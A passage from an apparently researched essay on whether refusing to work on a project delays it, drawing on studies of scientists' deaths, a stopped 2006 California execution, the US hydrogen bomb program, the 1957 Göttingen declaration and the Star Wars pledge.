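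*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closest to evidence on whether rivals step in. It examined the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists between 1975 and 2003, using an algorithm that matches papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been working. It compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Because these non-collaborators had already been writing most of the papers, their increase fully made up for the collaborators' decline within five years.

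Most of the new work came from people outside the subfield, who apparently had not wanted to challenge the star. It drew on different literature, and an unusually large share of it became highly cited. So eminent people may be more replaceable than they look, and a star who refuses could even speed up a field. But the newcomers didn't simply continue the star's research, which may matter to someone who refuses in order to prevent a particular design. The counts also leave out the star's own papers, so they understate what the subfield lost. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to big science, where a few large teams make up the whole field. Weapons laboratories and frontier AI labs are much more like that than like the small biomedical groups in the study.

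*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 star scientists who died suddenly, and matched each coauthor with a similar scientist whose star collaborator was still alive. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors, so the combined loss per death was roughly the whole output of two to four coauthors, on top of whatever the star would have produced.

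The coauthors who lost most worked on topics close to the star's. The closest and most recent collaborators lost only slightly more than others, which counts against missing skills in unfinished projects as the cause. Coauthors of well-connected stars lost no more than others, which counts against the star's influence over grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. A refuser who keeps talking to former colleagues would not deprive them of that source of ideas, even after stopping all work on the project.

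Most refusers aren't stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied more ordinary researchers in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* by linking American patents to tax records. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. Eight years later, the dead inventors' co-inventors earned 4% less than the living inventors' co-inventors, and their patents, weighted by later citations, were down by 15%.

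The loss was concentrated in teams that had worked together a lot. It didn't extend to colleagues in the same firm who had never shared a patent with the inventor, and most of it consisted of inventions that the inventor and a collaborator would have made together. Jaravel and colleagues also tested whether some pairs had been a good match from the start, but the data fit better with the idea that partners learn to work together over several projects. If so, resigning from a team after five years should harm the employer more than declining to join it, because an equally able recruit would lack those five years of working with the team. Resigning should also harm the resigner more, since they have already contributed five years of work.

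A refuser wants to know whether the employer's project suffers, which a co-inventor's later career doesn't directly show. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to answering that by studying 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. It too found a lasting fall in patents across all the surviving collaborators, though a moderate one. But collaborators who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor showed no fall. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues suggest that outsiders with the right knowledge are hard to find and slow to train, so the employer turns to people who already know the work and gives them better conditions to keep them.

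This is the best evidence here for the claim that the work will get done anyway. It doesn't show that the employer lost nothing, because the figures leave out the patents the dead inventor would have gone on to produce, and promotions and extra resources cost money. It also suggests that a resignation could give the colleagues who stay more bargaining power, because the employer depends more on them. They could use it to negotiate over what they work on as well as pay. We have to look to the cases to see whether anyone does this, since the inventors in the study had no reason to.

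In all of these studies, people died one at a time, and the rest of the field was available to take over. The Nazi dismissals of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, which began in 1933, removed many at once and barred them from replacing each other. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the damage with that done by Allied bombing, and scientists were evidently harder to replace than laboratories. Losing 10% of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not last.

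These dismissals are the natural experiment closest to a collective refusal, and they suggest that researchers are much harder to replace when many leave together. But the government drove these scientists out, whereas an employer facing a mass refusal can offer concessions to keep its staff. The scientists also kept working. Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Germany lost their work, but their dismissal probably made the atomic bomb appear sooner.

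### The execution that California could not staff

Two anaesthesiologists stopped an execution in California in 2006 by withdrawing from it, even though the job was far smaller than building a bomb and the state government employing them badly wanted it done.

Michael Morales had raped and murdered a 17-year-old, Terri Winchell, and San Quentin prison was due to execute him at 12:01 a.m. on 21 February. California gave prisoners a barbiturate to make them unconscious, then a drug to paralyse them, then a third to stop the heart. Both sides agreed that giving the last two drugs to a conscious person would be unconstitutional. The fullest account of what followed is *Morales v. Tilton*, by Fogel (2006), the federal judge who heard Morales's challenge. Prison logs suggested that in at least six of California's 13 lethal injections the prisoner may not have stopped breathing when he should have.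 On 14 February Fogel therefore let the state choose between using the barbiturate alone and having a qualified expert make sure that Morales was unconscious.

The state chose the expert. According to Human Rights Watch, it first proposed the prison warden, who had no medical background, and Fogel rejected the proposal. The state then hired two anaesthesiologists, and CBS News reported that one was a backup.

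Prison officials had apparently told the two doctors they would only have to observe. But on 19 February a federal appeals court approved the plan on the understanding that the doctors could take "all medically appropriate steps" to make Morales unconscious again if he woke. They received that opinion three or four hours before the execution, and almost immediately said they could not go on. In a statement quoted by American Medical News (2006), they explained that they had hoped to help verify a humane procedure, but that the state's new request was "ethically unacceptable".

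Hours of argument followed, including what the warden called "training" for the anaesthesiologists. At about 2:45 in the morning the state gave up on them and asked to use the barbiturate alone that evening. Fogel allowed this on condition that someone licensed to give intravenous drugs injected it directly, inside the execution chamber. The state was "unwilling or unable" to meet the condition, so the execution did not go ahead.

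The backup could not replace the first doctor because he or she had the same objection. The many-teams model leaves out such shared objections because it treats decisions as independent. The American Medical Association, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the California Medical Association all opposed doctors taking part in executions, so a third candidate would probably have objected too. Fogel's order ruled out unqualified substitutes, and the state had less than a day to find anyone else. In the formula, *e* was close to zero that night. It had not been zero a week earlier, when the state needed only observers and quickly found two.

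The refusal almost certainly delayed the execution, because the Supreme Court had declined to step in on 20 February and no other obstacle remained. The refusal also turned Fogel's conditional order into a stay, which led to a full hearing on how California carried out executions. A week after the failed execution, the governor's office held a 90-minute meeting and at first settled for what it called a "tweak" to the doses.

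The September hearing showed what kind of replacements California had been relying on. A former leader of the execution team, who had been in charge of the barbiturate, had once faced discipline for smuggling drugs into the prison. A nurse who had mixed the barbiturate for many executions testified, "We don't have training, really." Team members had failed to follow the manufacturer's simple directions for preparing it, and worked in light too dim to tell whether a prisoner was conscious. In December Fogel said the system was "broken, but it can be fixed". The profession's long-standing objection to executions had not prevented them, but it probably contributed to the poor standard of work that persuaded the court.

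California has not scheduled an execution since, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. The two doctors' refusal accounts for only part of those twenty years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* records that the state revised its procedure in 2007 and proposed a single-drug method in 2015, which its own regulatory office rejected the next year. Prison Legal News' *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA* reports that state courts had meanwhile blocked an earlier version because officials had skipped the required rule-making procedure. In 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium. None of these later steps depended on whether an anaesthesiologist would attend. If the two had stayed, though, Morales would probably have died that night, and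 another prisoner would have had to start the challenge again.

Other states had less trouble. Thirty-five of them used the same three-drug method in 2006, and Morales's case inspired similar lawsuits around the country. Florida halted executions that December, but Human Rights Watch (2006) links the halt to the execution of Angel Diaz two days before Fogel's ruling. Governor Jeb Bush ordered an inquiry after that execution. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's version of the three-drug method, and in 2015 it allowed states to use a different sedative, midazolam. A state could therefore keep the old method or change the drugs, and it needed a willing anaesthesiologist only if a court insisted on one.

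## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The United States government had years to find physicists to work on the hydrogen bomb, whereas California had less than a day to replace two doctors. Several of the country's best physicists thought it would be wrong to build the bomb.

### The Super and the Soviet test

The atomic bombs of 1945 got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light ones. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who built the first nuclear reactor, discussed the idea in early 1942 with Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist, and their colleagues came to call the proposed bomb the "Super". An atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Adding more deuterium would make a bigger explosion, so the bomb's power would be limited only by the weight that a plane or ship could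 carry.

By 1944 the theorists at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the ignition temperature, but tritium had to come from reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. The project then languished. According to *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein's (1989) history of the scientists' part in the decision to build the bomb, Teller later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on the project between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months.

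The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Los Alamos had assumed the Soviets would not have one until 1952. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a crash program on the Super, comparable in talent and money to the effort that had produced the first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington that month and warned that the Soviets might already be ahead.

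### The report of 30 October

The Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, and eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the meeting. The others present were Fermi, I. I. Rabi, Harvard's president James Conant, Caltech's president Lee DuBridge, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer two weeks earlier that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should not make one.

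The eight supported other work on nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously recommended studying how to produce more fissionable material, adapting atomic bombs for use on the battlefield, and continuing with the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make its fission more efficient. The members thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Even so, none would endorse a high-priority program to build it, and all hoped that the world could avoid the weapon. They also wanted the government to declassify enough about it for a public statement of policy.

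They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, all but Fermi and Rabi, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the bomb, writing that "a super bomb should never be produced". Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. Their annex condemned the bomb more harshly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but left more room for building one if the Soviets refused the pledge. It is unclear why a Soviet refusal should have mattered, since Fermi and Rabi agreed with the majority that atomic bombs were enough to retaliate for an attack with a Super.

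The technical objection was that only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked, and that the laboratory might need many tests even to learn that no design would. The strategic objection was that the Super would add little to the existing arsenal. In a letter that December, DuBridge calculated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only about 100 times the area, because area grows as the two-thirds power of energy. Real targets aren't that large, so about 30 atomic bombs would do the same job. Each Super would use the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs, and after allowing for other costs, DuBridge thought it would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed. The moral objection was that a weapon this large could not be confined to military targets, so using it would mean deciding to kill vast numbers of civilians.

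A better design could remove the technical objection and much of the strategic one, but would make the moral one more pressing. When such a design arrived in 1951, several opponents went to work on it.

The report was advice, and nobody on the committee had yet refused any work. But Rabi raised the possibility of refusal during the meeting. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, noted in his diary that Rabi expected the government to go ahead and thought the only question was who would be willing to join in.

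### The case for building it

The commissioners split three to two on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Lilienthal sent their joint memorandum to President Harry Truman with a covering letter (Lilienthal 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). In the memorandum, the commissioners warned that an all-out program would need the support of the scientific community, which they doubted they could get unless leading scientists understood and supported the policy behind it. Truman had this warning more than two months before he decided.

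The supporters' best argument was that an American decision not to build the bomb would not bind the Soviets. Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. When asked whether the United States could then do without one, Smyth wrote, "I don't know". Gordon Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a potential monopoly before anyone had properly studied the weapon's value. Secretary of State Dean Acheson listened to Oppenheimer and then asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

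The Joint Chiefs of Staff added that a single Super could destroy almost any target even if the bomber's aim was poor, and they expected it to deter war. Finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million, which they considered affordable. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the bomb and the United States not to.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw no ethical difference between scorching 1,000 square miles with one Super and doing the same with 143 atomic bombs. By his figures, American bombers had already killed 85,000 people in a single fire raid on Tokyo. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should not make it worse. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency but not Strauss's argument.

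Teller had used a version of the replacement argument as early as October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He thought that scientists should find out what is possible and leave it to the public and its representatives to decide what to build. But he also told Fermi that they could delay the bomb "by some years", which undermines the argument because it means that refusing to work could change when the bomb was built.

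The supporters were right about Soviet intentions. The physicist Herbert York, later the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950 (York, 1975, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). Oppenheimer was probably too hopeful when he told Alvarez, over lunch during the October meeting, that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans didn't.

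Truman made his decision on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. In his public statement, he directed the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, pressure from Congress and his trust in Acheson.

On 3 February, as the American Physical Society finished its meeting in New York, twelve prominent physicists issued a protest. They called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first. They did not pledge to stay away from the work, so this was not a collective refusal. The share of Americans polled who wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets before developing the bomb rose from about half around the time of Truman's announcement to 68% by March. The protest may have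 contributed to this rise, but the news of Truman's decision could have caused it by itself. The change in opinion had no effect on policy. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the bomb, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviets.

### Who would join in

Los Alamos now needed theorists. Teller published an appeal titled "Back to the Laboratories", in which he complained that physicists had been on "a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles then in fashion. Refusals are hard to count in this case because a physicist who stayed at a university may have objected to the bomb or may have preferred to study mesons.

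In March 1950 the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, reported to Washington on his attempts to recruit. Julian Schwinger at Harvard "won't come as things stand now", though he might if Conant encouraged him. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Universities were reluctant to release their best people. Bradbury blamed a lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Victor Weisskopf "and others whom they influence". The next month Teller complained that the advisory committee's attitude was a serious obstacle to recruiting.

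This is good evidence that dissent made posts harder to fill, since it dates from the time and comes from the people trying to fill them. But it shows the influence of a few senior people more than the effect of losing their own labour. Bradbury wanted Conant, a chemist running a university, to tell Schwinger that the work was respectable, not to do calculations himself.

The program found other people. John Wheeler, a theorist at Princeton, was on sabbatical in Europe and did not want to join. At breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would still be free of Soviet control without the bomb, and Wheeler left for Los Alamos. Younger physicists came too, including Marshall Rosenbluth, who worked in the theoretical division from 1950 to 1956, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Marshall Rosenbluth's Interview*.

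Wheeler was still short of theorists a year later, so he set up a second group at Princeton. He told Lawrence that, "seeing that the men won't come to the work," he would take the work to the men. He tried again to recruit Feynman, his former student, arguing that Feynman would make a bigger difference there than anywhere else in the national effort. Wheeler evidently did not think another competent theorist would do as well, but Feynman, who was planning a year in Brazil, declined. Rabi, a notable opponent of the bomb, had asked who would be willing to join in, but he became a consultant to the new group himself.

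### Bethe and Fermi

Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and in October 1949 Teller travelled to Ithaca, New York, to ask him to return. Teller's allies thought they could count on him. But Bethe then talked at length with Weisskopf and another physicist, George Placzek, about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. He and Weisskopf agreed that even if their side won, they would not want to preserve the world that remained, and he declined. In February 1950 he wrote to Bradbury that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", and that he would take no part in any discussion of it, though he might reconsider if war broke out.

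War broke out in Korea that June, and Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. He joined the effort properly in 1951, once there was a design that seemed likely to work, because he now saw the project as a race that the United States had to win. Rotblat had also made his decision based on whether there was a rival, leaving the atomic bomb project when he learned that there was none.

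Bethe's return was consistent with the condition he had set, but it meant that his refusal hindered the program much less. He stayed away while the laboratory was working on a design that was going to fail and returned once it had one worth developing. Refusals that lapse when a rival might succeed will often follow this pattern, because a discovery that makes a weapon feasible for one country is also a reason to think other countries may make the same discovery.

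A few months after calling the hydrogen bomb evil, Fermi was at Los Alamos working with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam on whether a reaction in deuterium would sustain itself. Their calculations in 1950 indicated that it would die out. Opponents of the Super would have welcomed this result, but the laboratory also learned from it that the design was wrong. If Fermi had refused to help, Los Alamos might have spent longer on that design and taken longer to find one that worked.

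### Missing people or a missing idea

The physicists who stayed away may have delayed the bomb, but for the first year after Truman's order, Los Alamos had no workable design. Estimates of the tritium required kept growing, and in November 1950 Dean, by then chairman of the Commission, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs. Teller could offer the advisory committee little except determination that autumn, though he complained that he lacked people for the calculations and for bold thinking.

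Ulam and Teller found the solution early in 1951. Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work, and they issued a joint secret report on 9 March. Their design used X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density before heating it, whereas earlier designs had used the bomb mainly to heat the fuel. The device no longer needed impractical amounts of tritium, and Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet".

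Truman gave his order a little over 13 months before that report, and the first full test took place less than 20 months after it. If refusals caused a long delay, they most likely did so by postponing the idea. The participants disagreed about whether refusals had postponed it.

Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, said that progress since Truman's order had been as fast as was technically feasible. He thought that the discovery behind the bomb had come from a series of accidents and Teller's inspiration, and that more staff and money could not have hurried it. Two years later, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that in January 1950 there had been "no clear technical program that could be followed". Teller thought that the idea had grown naturally out of earlier work and that a larger effort would have produced it sooner, perhaps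 in 1946 or 1947. He testified that if Oppenheimer had lent his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the country would have had the bomb about four years earlier.

Each account suited the person who gave it. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents praised his genius to show that nobody else had caused a delay, while Teller played it down. Bethe was also defending a program he had refused to join.

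Bethe's argument is weaker than it looks, because an unpredictable discovery can still come sooner if more people are looking for it. If a fifth more theorists would have shortened the 13-month wait in proportion, it would have lasted about 11 months, and the refusals delayed the discovery by about two. The real delay could be shorter, since the calculations also had to wait for computers that were only just coming into service, or longer, if one of the theorists who refused would have seen the answer at once.

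Refusal, however, explains little of Teller's four years. Few people worked on the Super from 1945 to 1949 because the laboratory's leaders and the Commission gave it a low priority. Most of the wartime staff had gone home to universities, and there is little reason to think that many left to avoid working on the hydrogen bomb. It is plausible that refusals delayed the work by some months after January 1950, but no record shows that a particular person's refusal delayed a milestone.

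After March 1951 even Teller, who had wanted the hydrogen bomb most, proved replaceable. He spent only two weeks at Los Alamos in the six months from mid-October. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super*, Bradbury kept him from directing the engineering of the first device, and Teller did not attend its test.

Teller had pressed for a second weapons laboratory, and one opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, despite Dean's earlier objections. It opened too late to make much difference to the first hydrogen bombs. In 1954 Bradbury said that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon in existence, and Fermi put its share of the work at perhaps 95%. But the suspicion that Los Alamos was half-hearted helped create a second permanent laboratory for designing nuclear weapons. To the extent that the refusals fed that suspicion, they increased the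 capacity that the refusers had wanted to limit.

### The tests, and what waiting would have cost

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First full hydrogen device, the size of a house |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | About 400 kilotons | Mostly fission, with some fusion fuel |
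| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true superbomb | About 1.6 megatons | Similar in principle to Bravo |

A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. Mike was roughly 700 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, as the committee recommended, and so would have had a bomb like King by the time of the Soviet test Joe 4. Joe 4 would then have only matched the American arsenal, and would have set off an American crash program with better computers and wider support than the real one.

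In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviets still test their superbomb in November 1955, and the Americans test theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. He thought a gap of a few months either way would not have mattered, because a country needs years to turn a first test into a large stockpile, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce one. In the world he considered most probable, the Soviets lack the stimulus of Mike and don't test a superbomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. He also saw a chance, much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power and could agree to do without the weapon.

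York's most probable world depends on how much the Mike test helped the Soviets. He thought they might have learned about the design from its fallout, but Yuli Khariton, one of their leading designers, later said their analysis had produced nothing useful. They did learn that a bomb of that size was possible. York's worst plausible world doesn't depend on how much Mike helped them. If Washington would have reacted to Joe 4 as quickly as he supposed, that world is enough to show that the advice was less reckless than Strauss and Teller believed.

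Mike came three years before the comparable Soviet test. If refusals had delayed the American program by a year, it would still have been about two years ahead, other things being equal. Bethe and those who urged him to return feared that the United States would lose the race if its physicists declined to work on the bomb. That fear turned out to be wrong, though they could not have known it at the time.

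### The price of dissent

Opponents made a last attempt to stop the bomb in 1952. Acheson had appointed a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer; Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war; and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel urged the government to postpone the Mike test and seek a ban on all such tests. It argued that neither side could develop the weapon without testing, and that each could detect the other's violations from a distance. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviets would use the pause to catch up and then break the ban. The panel found almost no support. Truman would have liked to delay the test by a few days so that it didn't fall so close to the presidential election on 4 November, but his officials decided that even this would be too wasteful.

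None of these opponents was in a position to withhold labour that the test needed. Bethe and Fermi had been, and they were helping.

Oppenheimer's influence was already declining. Several supporters of the bomb had lobbied against him, and that summer Truman let the advisory committee terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge lapse. The chemist Kenneth Pitzer had told the FBI that Oppenheimer persuaded outstanding scientists not to work on the project. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, partly because of his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Strauss by then chaired the Commission, which held a security hearing on Oppenheimer in April and May 1954.

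The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the 1949 report against Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer had said the committee opposed a crash program, but in the extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* he conceded that the annex he had signed opposed the program itself. He also testified that Seaborg had not expressed a view before the meeting, and had to admit this was untrue when Robb produced Seaborg's letter. Teller told the board he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands that he "understood better, and therefore trust more". All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb in 1949.

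The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Commission confirmed the decision at the end of June, with Smyth dissenting. His left-wing associations before the war and his past lies to security officers also counted against him, so he was not punished for dissent alone.

Oppenheimer advised against the hydrogen bomb but never refused to work on it. After losing the argument, he warmly supported the new design at a meeting he hosted in Princeton in June 1951. Bethe did refuse, in writing, and faced no security hearing like Oppenheimer's. Oppenheimer's accusers objected largely to his influence over other people's willingness to work on the bomb, which they evidently thought could slow its development.

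Many physicists shunned Teller after he testified. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision against Oppenheimer, 55 years after his death, on the grounds that the process had been flawed.

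## Two group refusals in the Cold War: West Germany in 1957 and Star Wars in 1985

The twelve American physicists who protested against the hydrogen bomb in February 1950 did not pledge to refuse work on it. Eighteen West German scientists went further in April 1957 and publicly refused to help make nuclear weapons. In 1985 and 1986, thousands of American academics pledged to take no money from President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence program. Neither refusal left a government short of workers. But experts who refuse also make their opinion of a weapon public, and hiring replacements doesn't undo that.

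### The eighteen and Adenauer

West Germany founded its army, the Bundeswehr, in 1955. NATO practised using atomic bombs against enemy bases in an exercise that year, and *Kampf dem Atomtod* puts the resulting estimate of West German casualties at 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded. In 1956 the United States said it was willing in principle to supply its European allies with tactical nuclear weapons, which armies can use against troops on the battlefield. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, wanted the Bundeswehr to have them.

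The physicists first tried to settle the matter in private. They knew Strauß, who had chaired the government's atomic commission when several of them sat on it. According to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?* (2007), Otto Hahn, a discoverer of nuclear fission, was one of his deputies there. In a letter that Kollert (2000) quotes, they told Strauß that none of them would work on producing a German nuclear weapon, and that they would have to speak out if this government or a later one meant to buy or make such weapons. They said they would keep the letter confidential if he gave them a binding assurance that their fears were groundless.

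The talks with Strauß failed. On 5 April 1957, Adenauer publicly played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons, according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*. A week later, eighteen scientists, including Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published a declaration written mainly by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They began by correcting the chancellor, explaining that a tactical atomic bomb is as destructive as any other atomic bomb. The declaration appears in English in the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957* (1957).

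Bopp, Born and the other signers recommended that West Germany voluntarily do without nuclear weapons of every kind. They said that none of them would work on producing, testing or using such weapons, but that they wanted to continue their research on peaceful nuclear energy.

The refusal did little to obstruct the government's plans. Adenauer wanted American weapons, which American laboratories had already designed and German soldiers would learn to operate, so he didn't need Heisenberg's help. Unlike the American advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but left themselves free to work on it, the eighteen refused to take part, though nobody was offering them the work. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) took their statement as a hint that they would not cooperate if Germany ever tried to develop its own bomb.

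Adenauer was furious because a federal election was only five months away. He replied that the scientists lacked the knowledge to judge the question, then met several of them on 17 April. Afterwards the government announced that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask its physicists to work on them. The announcement fully met the terms of their refusal but made no concession on American weapons.

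In September Adenauer's party won 50.2% of the vote. A national protest movement called Fight Nuclear Death, which the University of Göttingen traces to the declaration, spread in 1958 but could not stop the plan. On 25 March 1958 parliament voted to equip the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons. In practice this meant aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, while the warheads stayed in American custody.

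### Why West Germany built no bomb

West Germany never built a bomb, and Ossietzky (2017), a left-wing magazine, links this to the movement that grew out of the declaration. The timing weakens the case for crediting the eighteen physicists, who in 1957 refused to do something their government had already ruled out. In October 1954, as part of the settlement that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, Adenauer had promised that the country would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. The American warheads also gave the Bundeswehr much of what a national bomb would have, at less expense and with less alarm among the neighbours.

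The 1954 promise did not cover weapons made abroad, and Strauß tried to take advantage of this. In 1957 and 1958, after the declaration, he negotiated with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together. The plan collapsed when Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended French participation. If the plan had gone ahead, French scientists could have done much of the work that the eighteen had refused.

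No later chancellor tried to break the 1954 promise, but the declaration might have mattered more if one had. West Germany had few senior nuclear physicists, and the eighteen included many of the best known, who were also training the next generation. Anyone recruiting for a national bomb would have faced the same trouble as Norris Bradbury at Los Alamos in 1950, when a few respected physicists made others reluctant to come. That would probably have slowed the project and embarrassed the government.

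The signers also had something to gain, since a profession that wanted public support for reactors had good reason to distance itself from bombs. Lorenz, in a thesis on the eighteen, finds that they acted together from a variety of motives, and discusses the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physicists. This makes the refusal weaker evidence of how strongly the signers objected, though it doesn't show that they were insincere.

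### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Unlike Adenauer, its managers wanted academics' help. In March 1985 James Ionson, the astrophysicist who ran SDI's basic research office, briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions on the work the program would pay for, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO*.

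Ionson apparently wanted academics' reputations as well as their labour. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, in Physics Today, reports that he had said academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous". Paul Gray, the president of MIT, called this manipulative and said his university "will not be so used". In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles later asked Ionson whether his office existed partly to win support on campuses. Ionson called the suggestion "absolute garbage".

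In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking SDI money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two groups later circulated a joint pledge around the country. Signers of the pledge, which Thomsen (2018) reprints in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that no system could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet attack and that a more limited system would speed up the arms race.

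The pledge also answered the excuse that someone else would take the grant. It warned researchers who opposed SDI that taking part would help make the program politically acceptable. A replacement might do the research equally well, but an eminent critic who stayed out would at least not lend the program their reputation.

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October, the organisers told The Christian Science Monitor that nearly 60% of the faculty in 20 of the top-ranked physics departments had signed (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*). Physics Today counted 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois, and *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported 42 of 56 at Princeton.

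### Parnas and the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had no general objection to military work and had advised the US Navy for years. In 1985 the SDI office offered him $1,000 a day to serve on a nine-member panel on the computing a missile shield would need. He resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called this the first known resignation by a scientist the office had hired.

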